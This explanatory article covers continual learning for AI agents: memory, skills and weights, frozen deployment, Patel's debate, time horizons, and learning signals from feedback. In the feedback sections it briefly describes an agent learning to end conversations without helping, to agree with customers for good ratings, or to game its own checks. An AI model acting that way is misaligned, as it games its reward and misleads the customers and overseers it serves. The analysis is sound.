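# Continual Learning as a Route to Expert AI Agents

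## Continual learning and the parts of an agent that can change

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep learning from its work after release and to retain what it has learned. The term comes from research on neural networks, where it meant training one network on a series of tasks without losing its ability to do the earlier ones. Researchers now also apply it to agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out tasks with many steps, such as finding a customer's record, changing it, checking the result and writing a reply. Most agents learn little from their work, because the model stays the same between jobs and whatever the agent works out in one job is lost unless another part of the system saves it.

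### The model, the context window and the harness

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights. In the longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning is training a trained model on new data, such as a few thousand good support chats. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Deployment is the period after release, when people use the model for real work.

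At any moment during deployment, the model can draw on only its weights and its context window, which is the text it can take into account at once. That text includes the instructions, the conversation so far and tool results. The model normally loses it when the session ends.

The rest of the agent is the harness, the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and keeps its files and notes. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of the harness into memory, skills and protocols. Memory is information the agent can write down and read back later. Skills are procedures it can call on. Protocols are standing rules for how the model deals with its surroundings, such as system prompts and rule files. The agent's persistent state is everything outside the weights that it keeps from one task to the next.

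### A bank-support agent on its first and hundredth day

Suppose a bank deploys an agent in its customer chat. On the first day, a customer writes that she has lost her debit card and has just moved. The agent searches the bank's policy documents, finds one about address changes and another about replacement cards, changes the address, and then tries to order the card. The order fails because the bank blocks new cards for ten days after an address change to prevent fraud. A human colleague takes over and leaves a correction saying that in such cases the agent should order the card first, for pickup at a branch, and then change the address.

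On the hundredth day, another customer reports a lost card and a new address. Whether he gets a replacement card depends on what happened to the correction, which could have been stored in any of several places.

| Place | What it would hold | When it would help on day one hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The correction itself, as part of the conversation | Only if the same session is still running |
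| Memory store (a searchable collection of past cases or written lessons) | A short rule: when a customer has lost a card and moved, order the card before changing the address | If the agent searches and finds the rule |
| Skill | A stored procedure for lost cards, as instructions or code | If the agent loads the skill |
| Standing instructions | One more line in the system prompt or a rule file | In every session, at the price of some room in the context window each time |
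| Tools and harness code | A check in the address tool that looks for a missing card first | Whenever the agent uses that tool |
| Weights | Small changes to many numbers, after fine-tuning on this and similar cases | In every session and without a search, if the training worked |

*Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the parts of an agent that can be updated: weights, context window, memory banks, scaffold (roughly, the code of the harness) and tools. The table follows this list but splits some of the items. The bank could also rewrite its policy document, which would help the human staff too, but that would improve the bank's library rather than the agent.

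Hou and colleagues describe a trade-off between storing a lesson in an agent's weights, external memory or context. Adding a lesson to the weights takes the most work, but the model can use it reliably afterwards. A written note in external memory is easy to add and easy for a person to read, but the agent has to retrieve it each time it uses it. Text in the context window is the quickest to access but is lost the soonest.

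### Why released models stay frozen

Developers normally rule out the last row of the table. They train a model, test it and release it frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while it is in use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling such a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

Developers keep a deployed model's weights fixed largely because of testing. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. When a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, it tests the same weights that users will get, so its findings hold until the next version. If the weights kept changing, the findings would soon no longer describe the model in use. Mistakes would also be harder to undo,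 because there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights, whereas a harmful document can be deleted from a collection.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, name three drawbacks of updating weights: the need for training infrastructure, the need to repeat evaluation and safety checks after every update, and the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which later training causes a large loss of earlier abilities. They consider these drawbacks prohibitive for many organizations. Their company makes a memory product for agents with frozen models, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the problems they describe are real.

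Shared weights are also difficult to update because one set serves millions of people with different histories and preferences, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that the weights have no mechanism for telling those people apart. If the bank's rule about cards went into a shared model, it would reach the agents of every other bank, including banks where the rule is wrong. Malicious users would also be able to change the model for everyone. Transformer gives the example that people could easily push a model towards racism if every piece of feedback changed it.

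A bank that runs its own copy of an open model avoids the sharing problem, but it still has to pay for the training and repeat the tests.

Freezing also has drawbacks, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates with an imaginary coding assistant. The assistant was trained in January, so its training data doesn't include software libraries released in March. It also still makes the same mistake on a team's code after a hundred corrections.

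### The update rule

The possibilities in the table fit into one formula, which Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026) give in *Continual Learning Exam*, the paper behind a benchmark of linked professional assignments:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The symbol θ stands for the weights and s for the persistent state. The experience e is what the learner can learn from at that point: records of its interactions, the results of its tool calls, and any scores, corrections or training examples that someone supplies. The update U is any procedure that takes the old weights, the old state and the experience and produces new weights and a new state. The index n counts updates rather than tasks, since one long task may lead to several updates and one update may draw on a week of tasks.

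For an agent with a frozen model the formula becomes

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

The weights stay the same, and only the state changes. In the bank's case, e is the record of the failed card order and the colleague's correction, and the new state is the old one plus a rule. The agent can still act differently on day one hundred, because the harness can place that rule in the context window and the model's output depends on its input as well as its weights. If the bank also fine-tuned its own model every month on corrected cases, both the weights and the state would change.

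Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, express the same idea in terms of behavior. They describe the system's output as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is everything inside the system that can carry information from the past, including memories and weights. As long as z keeps its starting value, the same question produces the same distribution of answers for every user on every day, but once z changes, the distribution can differ between days and between users.

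Even a harness that saved a line of meaningless text after every chat would satisfy the formula. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the aim that updates should improve later performance while preserving useful earlier abilities. Their benchmark is one attempt to measure whether an agent meets that aim.

The formula also does not specify who runs the update. Zhao and colleagues rank learners in five tiers by how much they decide for themselves. In the first tier, fixed rules determine what the agent keeps and when. In the second, the agent makes those decisions as it works, within a familiar family of tasks. Agents in the third tier apply their way of learning to unfamiliar fields, those in the fourth design their own investigations, and those in the fifth choose their own research problems. Zhao and colleagues place current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex in the first tier, with signs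 of the second. If an agent's notes include instructions on how to take better notes, an update can change how later updates work. Zhao and colleagues count such a change as recursive self-improvement if it improves the learning process and the agent retains it.

### A yes-or-no test and a matter of degree

The LessWrong essay starts from a lower bar. An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, whichever part of it they change. How effective a learner it is comes in degrees, and depends on how far the agent:

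- constantly undergoes persistent updates during deployment;
- learns useful new knowledge and capabilities efficiently from those updates;
- avoids catastrophic forgetting of what it could already do.

Many coding agents already meet this definition, since they keep project notes and instructions in files from one session to the next. The essay still calls current agents very weak at continual learning. So two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether agents have continual learning, if one is using the yes-or-no test and the other the scale. Efficiency is the criterion that separates the bank's agent from a good new employee, who needs one blocked card to learn the rule and may well guess from it that other orders will fail after an address change too.

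Definitions also differ on which parts of an agent count. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights, which excludes a chatbot that recalls a user's name from an earlier chat. Pacchiardi and colleagues include learning within a single session, where only the text in the context window changes, so they call a system frozen only if it does not adapt even within a session. That is a much stricter condition than having a frozen model, because an agent can change a good deal while its model's weights stay fixed. The broad definition is more useful for asking how an agent could become good at a job, because it allows a comparison of all the rows in the table. The narrow definition covers only the changes that are hardest to inspect and reverse.

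*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that the field has reduced continual learning to managing context and limiting forgetting, when the core of the subject is growing more competent as the world changes. It distinguishes two kinds of change. The agent may meet new domains, as when the bank moves it from cards to mortgages, or the facts may change while the task stays the same. Suppose that on day sixty the bank reverses its rule, so that a card order now fails unless the new address is already on file. The lesson from day one is now wrong, which is a case of concept drift. An agent that retains that lesson perfectly will do worse than one that never learned it, so retention alone is not an adequate definition of continual learning.

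### Neighboring ideas

Several older terms overlap with continual learning. In online learning, as Zhao and colleagues explain, predictions, feedback and updates alternate as the data arrive. For example, a program that scores card payments for fraud and adjusts itself after every confirmed case is an online learner. It can do that job well even if it forgets last year's fraud patterns, provided they do not come back. Continual learning also requires that useful knowledge lasts and helps with later work.

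In test-time training, a system turns its current input into a training exercise and uses it to update some of its weights, or a special adaptive memory, before or while it answers. The update contributes to continual learning if it persists, but if it is discarded at the end of a long document, the system has learned nothing for the next one. Hou and colleagues make the same distinction for all extra computation at the time of use. An agent that tries twenty solutions and submits the best one may give a better answer, but the process usually leaves the agent itself unchanged.

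Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document collection and adds the results to the model's input, becomes part of continual learning when the agent's experience changes the collection. The bank's agent could search on day one, and it found both policy documents but failed because neither mentioned the other. If it searched the same documents on day one hundred, it would fail again. Tablan and colleagues tested the difference with agents that handled simulated bank customers, could search a complete set of roughly 700 policy documents, and met each task four times. Success rates stayed flat for the agents that had only the documents and rose for those that could also write lessons after each attempt and search them later.

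Developers also retrain their models from time to time, partly on what they have learned from users. This counts as an update under the formula, since experience changes the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues nevertheless exclude new releases, along with one-off fine-tuning by a user, because neither is continuous or autonomous. The boundary is not sharp, since a developer who retrained every few hours on new records from deployment would be doing something very close to continual learning. If the developer retrained only twice a year, the bank's agent would repeat its mistake for months.

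### Where the idea comes from

Zhao and colleagues date the problem to 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a neural network that learns tasks one after another can overwrite what it learned earlier, because all the tasks share the same weights. In the 1990s, Mark Ring, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and others working on lifelong learning set a more ambitious goal, that earlier learning should make later learning easier. In the classical form of the problem, a network must keep its total expected error low over all the tasks it has met so far, with little access to data from the earlier ones. Researchers produced a range of methods for doing this in deep networks in 2016 and 2017. Hou and colleagues find three assumptions behind this tradition: learning happens in a training stage before deployment, its results go into the weights, and the updates follow error gradients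 on data that comes from outside or was collected earlier. Language models loosened all three assumptions. In 2020 researchers showed that a large model could pick up a task from a few examples in its context without any change to its weights, and from 2023 agents began to save material from one attempt to use in the context of the next. Reflexion wrote short reflections on its failures, and Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, saved working code as skills for later use.

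### How an agent can lose a lesson

When the agent gets the card order wrong again on day one hundred, people at the bank may well complain that it forgot, which could mean any of three different faults.

The agent may never have stored the lesson. If the correction it received on day one was only in the context window, it would have been lost when the session closed. This is the default for a frozen model without a memory, and a larger context window only delays the loss.

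Sometimes the lesson is in the memory store, but the agent does not find it. In the system that Tablan and colleagues tested, a stored rule reaches the model only if the agent decides to search and its query matches the rule. A rule filed under "address change" may not come up when a customer writes that his wallet is gone. The agent can also find a rule and ignore it. To prevent this, Tablan and colleagues instruct the agent to reread any verified rule before an important action and either follow it or state why it does not apply.

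The third fault is that learning something new can make the agent lose an older ability. Suppose the bank fine-tunes its model on a few hundred corrected card cases. The agent now handles lost cards well, but makes errors with foreign transfers that it used to get right. A large loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting.

The bank can tell these faults apart with simple checks. If the rule is not in the store, nobody saved it. If the rule is there, and the agent succeeds once someone pastes it into the conversation, the search was at fault. To detect the loss of an older ability, the bank has to rerun tasks that the agent could do before the update, because the loss does not show up in either check or in any test on lost cards.

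## Why general ability can fall short of expertise, and whether learning on the job is what is missing

A bank whose agent keeps forgetting what it learns could improve the agent's memory or wait for a more capable model that needs to learn less. How much waiting would help depends on what separates an expert from a capable newcomer.

### What an expert has that a newcomer lacks

Suppose the bank hires an experienced adviser from a competitor. She knows banking law, writes well and has dealt with thousands of lost cards. On her first day she could still make the agent's mistake, because she would not have learned elsewhere about this bank's ten-day block on new cards.

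Someone could write that fact down for her. She also has to learn unwritten conventions. For example, the fraud team answers the phone within minutes but leaves emails until the next day. Exceptions take longer to learn. A customer in hospital may deserve a courier delivery that the policy doesn't mention, while another caller with a similar story is a fraudster. After a year she can usually tell them apart, and she gets the ordinary cases right nearly every time.

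Expertise in this sense is the ability to do a particular job reliably in a particular place, including its unusual cases. General ability helps with all of it. A careful newcomer might check what an address change does to other orders before making one, and so find the block without causing a failure. But however intelligent she is, she cannot deduce a local rule that she has never seen and cannot look up.

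### Reliability over many steps and many attempts

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, then it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
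|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

In real work, an agent can often notice an error and repair it. If an agent that gets 95% of steps right catches and repairs half of its errors, its success rate rises to 97.5% per step and it finishes 60% of 20-step tasks. Errors are also rarely independent. An agent that does not know about the card block will fail with every customer who has moved and lost a card, however good it is at everything else.

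The measure pass^k captures consistency as the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts, averaged over the tasks in a test. Consistency matters in work such as customer service at a bank, where the agent gets one attempt per customer and customers with the same problem expect the same result. If a tester runs a task n times and sees c successes, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. With 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 2, that is 28/45, or 62%. The better-known pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts works, which suits a programmer who can pick the best of several drafts.

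Two agents with the same average success rate can differ widely on pass^k. Suppose an erratic agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while a consistent agent always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two. Both average 80%, but the erratic agent has a pass^5 of 33% and the consistent one has 80%. Learning on the job should help the consistent agent more, because its failures probably come from a missing fact or procedure, and one good lesson could fix a task permanently.

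### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast, and by June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with the show. They rewrote transcripts, picked clips to post and drafted essays with him. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, and his main complaint was that they did not get better with practice as a person would. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that this makes continual learning a major bottleneck. His argument has four premises:

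1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A model can adapt to its user within a session, but it loses what it has learned when the session ends.
3. Better instructions cannot replace practice.
4. Reinforcement learning does not fill the gap, because someone would have to build a training environment for each small part of a job.

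Patel concluded that models could do many parts of an office job passably but could not hold the job. He guessed that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had disagreed on the podcast. He expected white-collar work to be automated within five years even if progress stalled, because the work is so valuable and data on it is easy enough to collect. Patel was willing to bet at even odds that an AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that by 2032 one would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

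### How well the premises hold up

People learn at work, but they also arrive with a lot of training. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, points to American doctors, who complete college, four years of medical school and a residency that loses money for the hospital. He accepts an estimate that people spend one hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little less than half of that learning on the job. By that estimate, professionals, like models, do most of their learning outside work.

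In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it but thought something other than a lack of learning was holding models back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, the models of 2025 could not match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused or were poor at working as agents, problems that more experience at one company would not have fixed.

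The claim that models start afresh in every session has held up least well. Patel's example was writing an essay with a model. Its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs, but improved after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. Mowshowitz answers that if a few paragraphs are enough, Patel could save a set of such exchanges and give them to the model at the start of every session. Patel also complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo an improvement they had worked hard on because compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary, had dropped the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests putting the reason in a code comment, where the agent will see it before changing anything, though he had not tested this.

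Both fixes keep the lesson in persistent state, and products now do something similar. A sponsor's message published with Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, describes an agent that suggests edits and picks clips for Patel's team with the help of a file of his preferences. The advertisement shows that the agent no longer starts from nothing on the tasks Patel complained about, though it is poor evidence that the agent does them well.

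Patel's case against instructions rests on an analogy with learning the saxophone. A student makes one attempt, and the teacher sends her away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel says nobody will learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Mowshowitz is not so sure, because the notes can run to millions of words, the student can build and use tools, and the teacher can call back the same student in the same state as often as he likes. Mowshowitz says that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone.

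Mowshowitz has the stronger argument for much office work. The bank could add a check to its address tool to prevent the card error from recurring. But the bank's engineers would then be doing the learning, and they would have to do it again for the next problem. Mowshowitz himself imagines a team working on the fixes. Some kinds of judgement, such as how to tell a worried customer from a fraudster, are also hard to teach through instructions.

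Greenblatt thinks that reinforcement learning differs from how people learn at work only in degree, and that Patel mistakes this for a difference in kind. He suggests that people mostly learn at work by noticing, or hearing from a colleague, that something went well or badly, and then adjusting. Training could do the same with a model. It works less well at present because models are worse than people at judging their own work, especially once training rewards them for passing their own checks, and because they learn less from each example. Greenblatt expects progress on both, and thinks that some simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably already fix Patel's podcasting problems. He guesses that companies have not turned this into an easy-to-use product because they have easier gains to make elsewhere.

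A difference of degree can still decide whether an agent learns anything useful. Suppose a human adviser might need two examples to learn a certain kind of case, while a training method needs 500. If the bank sees ten such cases a year, collecting 500 would take 50 years.

### Training skills in advance

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument based on AI companies' spending. The companies pay suppliers to build environments in which models practice using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that if they won't, AI with human-level general ability is not close. He quotes Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, who notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars on experts who write questions and example answers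 for exactly the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge takes this as a sign that the models "still lack the critical core of learning".

This dilemma leaves out other reasons to teach models specific skills now. A company might expect models to learn on the job in three years and still want to sell one that can use Excel today. Teaching a common skill once is also more efficient than having every customer's agent learn it separately, as Patel accepts for browsers and other standard tools.

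Patel's stronger point is about skills that only one workplace needs. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work is looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees, but says it would not be worth training a model for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task in the same laboratory. A person learns such skills from a few remarks and some practice. He thinks every job is full of these small tasks, and that they change from day to day.

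Patel also rejects the explanation that firms are simply slow to adopt new technology. He cites Steven Byrnes, who observes that skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy at once, and that human-level AI could do the same. The comparison only partly supports Patel, because while such immigrants learn quickly at work, employers also know how to hire people and can hold them responsible for mistakes.

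### What frozen models have achieved since

The evaluator METR tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, researchers record how long human experts take to complete a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time. The time horizon is the expert completion time at which the model has a chosen chance of success, usually 50%.

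In March 2025, shortly before Patel's first essay, the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models are all frozen. In this respect, Greenblatt's comment has held up well, since better models have closed most of the gap he described in software engineering without learning on the job.

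Time horizon estimates are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

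A bank would also need a success rate far above 50%. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

Time horizons are also limited as evidence about expertise in one organization. The human times come from skilled testers who attempted METR's tasks, so a long horizon means that a model compares well with capable people on that kind of task. It does not show how the model compares with someone who has spent five years at the bank. Results were also weaker on some tasks METR included that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful.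 The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation that METR would want probably takes both good research taste and some knowledge of what METR has already tried, and the result does not show which was missing.

### How agents do on a company's own work

Data from inside AI companies addresses the question more directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

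Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the internal figures from OpenAI and Google with the METR-style time horizons expected for the same models, which he extrapolated from their scores on an index of other benchmarks. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, though the exact ratios depend on his extrapolation. His numbers imply that the agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

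Even if the true ratios are a good deal smaller, the same models evidently do much worse on a company's own work than on a benchmark. They may lack local knowledge, or real tasks may be messier, with vague goals and results that are hard to check, or both. A model that learned on the job might still struggle with messier tasks. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give the same agent the same work with and without its accumulated experience and compare the scores.

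### Where the disagreement stood in late 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said this was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind because he thinks AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, so models that are good at checkable problems could soon automate AI research and then make very fast progress on everything else.

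Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the forecast *AI 2027*, had made a similar argument to Patel in a comment under the 2025 essay. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI programmers to speed up the necessary research. In December 2025 Patel still found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could figure out how to build a better learner.

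In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still argues that current models' weakness at learning holds back their productivity. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he now expects automated research to remove this bottleneck sooner than he had thought.

In September 2026 Patel discussed the same questions with Millidge, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. He asked what technical obstacle could still prevent superintelligence by 2036. Millidge answered that models might become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment and still fall short in the real world, because they generalize poorly and nobody solves continual learning. He considered this unlikely, since reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent. Schulman, who expects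 AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work within three or four years, described a cycle in which each new model amazes people and then starts to seem dumb after about a month. He blamed poor judgement and the models' inability to check their own work well enough, one of the two weaknesses Greenblatt had named a year earlier. It may also take users about a month to run into the exceptions in their own jobs.

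Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed doubt that any fixed model can be enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant updating. They have founded a company to build agents that learn this way. Their argument is a good reason to expect agents will need to keep learning, but it does not settle whether that learning has to change the weights. Greenblatt thought better continual learning might well come from improving how models learn in context.

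Developers may also replace their models so often that the difference matters less. In Kokotajlo's scenario, they fine-tune weekly and later daily on a growing amount of data from real jobs. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese news report by 张 (Zhang) on the September discussion, the three researchers also expect the interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour, at which point they would call continual learning solved. O'Neill warned that models begin to lose older abilities after a few hundred small updates of the usual kinds. And even an hourly release would help the bank's agent with lost cards only if someone had added the ten-day rule to the training data and made sure it was right.

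## Getting a reliable learning signal from real work

The bank's agent could learn about the ten-day block because a colleague noticed the failed order and left a correction. Most episodes (complete attempts at a task, from request to result) end with much less feedback. The customer says thanks or closes the window, and nobody at the bank reviews the conversation. The agent has to learn from signals like these, whether it stores the lesson in a note, a skill or its weights.

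### What an episode can teach

| Channel | Example at the bank | What the agent can learn | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail verdict | The card system rejects an order | Whether the attempt worked | Gives no remedy |
| Correction | A colleague writes that the card order comes first | What to do instead | Takes a person's time and may be wrong |
| Edit to a draft | An adviser rewrites a reply before sending it | Which words to change, and to what | Leaves out the reason, which may be personal taste |
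| Complaint | A customer writes that his card never came | That something went wrong, and sometimes what | Comes from only some customers |
| Later outcome | A borrower repays a loan or defaults | Whether a judgement was right | Arrives late and has other causes |
| The agent's own review | The agent rereads the record of a failed order | A possible cause and remedy | May repeat the original misunderstanding |

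*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides such feedback into two types. Evaluative signals show how good an action was, and directive signals show how it should have been different. "Thanks, looks good" is purely evaluative. A comment that the agent should have checked a file first contains both types, as does an error message that points to a particular line of code. Almost every reply gives some evidence about quality, but only some contain a usable instruction.

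The agent's own review adds no new facts. In the lost-card case, the agent could notice that the card order failed soon after the address change and guess that the two were connected. To find out, it would have to ask someone, find a document or try the two steps in reverse with the next customer.

### How much information a verdict carries

Information theory offers a way to compare these channels. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, a pass or fail verdict carries on average

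H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a task that the agent solves 25% of the time, a success carries 2 bits, because it is surprising, and a failure carries 0.42 bits. The average is 0.81 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, then falls to 0.29 bits at 95% and 0.08 bits at 99%. An agent that is already good and needs to become reliable therefore learns very little from each verdict.

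A correction can provide far more information than a failed attempt. Suppose the agent can think of 64 equally plausible ways to handle a lost card and a new address, and only one works. A colleague who names the right one provides 6 bits, while a first failed attempt rules out one option and provides about 0.02 bits. Trying them one by one would take 32 or 33 attempts on average, each with a real customer.

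Verdicts are even less efficient on long tasks. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) considers tasks on which an agent writes more than a million tokens (words or parts of words). A verdict at the end of such a task supplies less than a millionth of a bit per token, while learning to predict ordinary text supplies about 3 bits per token, even late in training.

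These figures are upper limits, so a model may learn less. Scoring partial success can also raise the limit. Bits don't measure usefulness, since success or failure always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters to anyone. Similarly, much of the information in a colleague's correction is in its phrasing, but the agent needs only the procedure.

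### Finding the action that caused the result

An agent that fails after 20 actions has to work out which of them to change. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. In the lost-card case, the error appeared at the card order, but the mistake was the address change, which had gone through without an error. A judge that scored each action by its immediate result would approve the address change and blame the card order.

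If the agent knows only whether each episode succeeded, it can compare episodes to find likely causes of failure. For example, if it checks the customer's identity in successes and failures alike, that step is probably not the cause. If it changes the address first mainly in failures, that order is a more likely cause. This method works, but it needs many episodes.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, encountered the problem while training its coding agent, Composer. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes runs that span hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one example, the agent calls a tool that does not exist, receives the message "Tool not found" and carries on. One such error among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final score, so training on that score does little to prevent it. Cursor's remedy depends on knowing where the error occurred. Cursor inserts a short hint at that point,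 such as a list of the available tools, and sees how the model's choices change. Cursor then trains the model towards those choices for that turn only.

Wang and colleagues score every step as well as the outcome. A second model votes on each action based on what the action returned, and the average vote is added to the outcome score during training. This raised the final score from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used tools to solve mathematics problems, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for an agent that operated a graphical interface, though the second agent was tested on tasks it had also trained on. Step scores help most with mistakes that show up immediately, such as a missing tool, and less with those that don't, such as the address change.

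A user's next message can also help locate the fault in an answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The researchers show the model the complaint and recompute the probability of each word in its original answer. Each word's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If a word's probability falls from 80% to 10%, its score is about −2.1, and training makes the word less likely next time. One complaint can therefore penalize the surplus words but not the "YES".

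### Late and missing feedback

A coding agent's mistakes often show up within minutes, when a test fails. A loan approved by an agent may take years to default, and the cause may be unforeseeable, such as the borrower losing her job. By then, the bank may also have replaced the agent's model several times. To learn from the default, the bank must have kept a record of the information the agent had when it approved the loan. The bank could instead use an earlier sign, such as a missed payment, but some people who miss a payment still repay in full.

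Often no feedback arrives. Kleine Buening and colleagues began with about 20,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, and about 6,000 ended after a single answer. Those users may have been satisfied, or they may have given up. If the bank counted the lack of a reply as success, its agent could learn to give answers that end conversations without helping the customer.

Some decisions prevent the feedback that would show whether they were right. A bank that uses an agent to screen loan applications never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. If the agent learns only from approved loans, the bank can correct it for being too generous but not for being too strict.

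### Noisy and biased feedback

Suppose customers rate the agent with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and one rating in five is wrong about whether the agent solved the problem. For a task with a 25% success rate, each rating then carries 0.21 bits of information about success, compared with 0.81 bits if every rating were correct.

Random errors cancel out over enough cases, but a bank may not have enough. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 6,000 chats with each version of the agent to detect an improvement from 80% to 82% of problems solved. With 100 suitable chats a day split between the two versions, the comparison would take four months.

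Bias in customer ratings does not cancel out as more ratings are collected. Customers may give low ratings to an agent that correctly refuses to skip a security check, and high ratings to one that agrees with everything they say. Training on more of these ratings would make the agent worse. Corrections from colleagues can be wrong too, but the bank can check one written rule against its policy much more easily than it can identify a bias shared by 10,000 ratings.

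### Successes reached by luck

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from an accurate verdict on its work. Suppose it changes a customer's address before ordering her a card, and the order goes through only because her type of account is exempt from the block that an address change normally triggers. If the agent saves that sequence as a success, it will fail with customers whose accounts aren't exempt.

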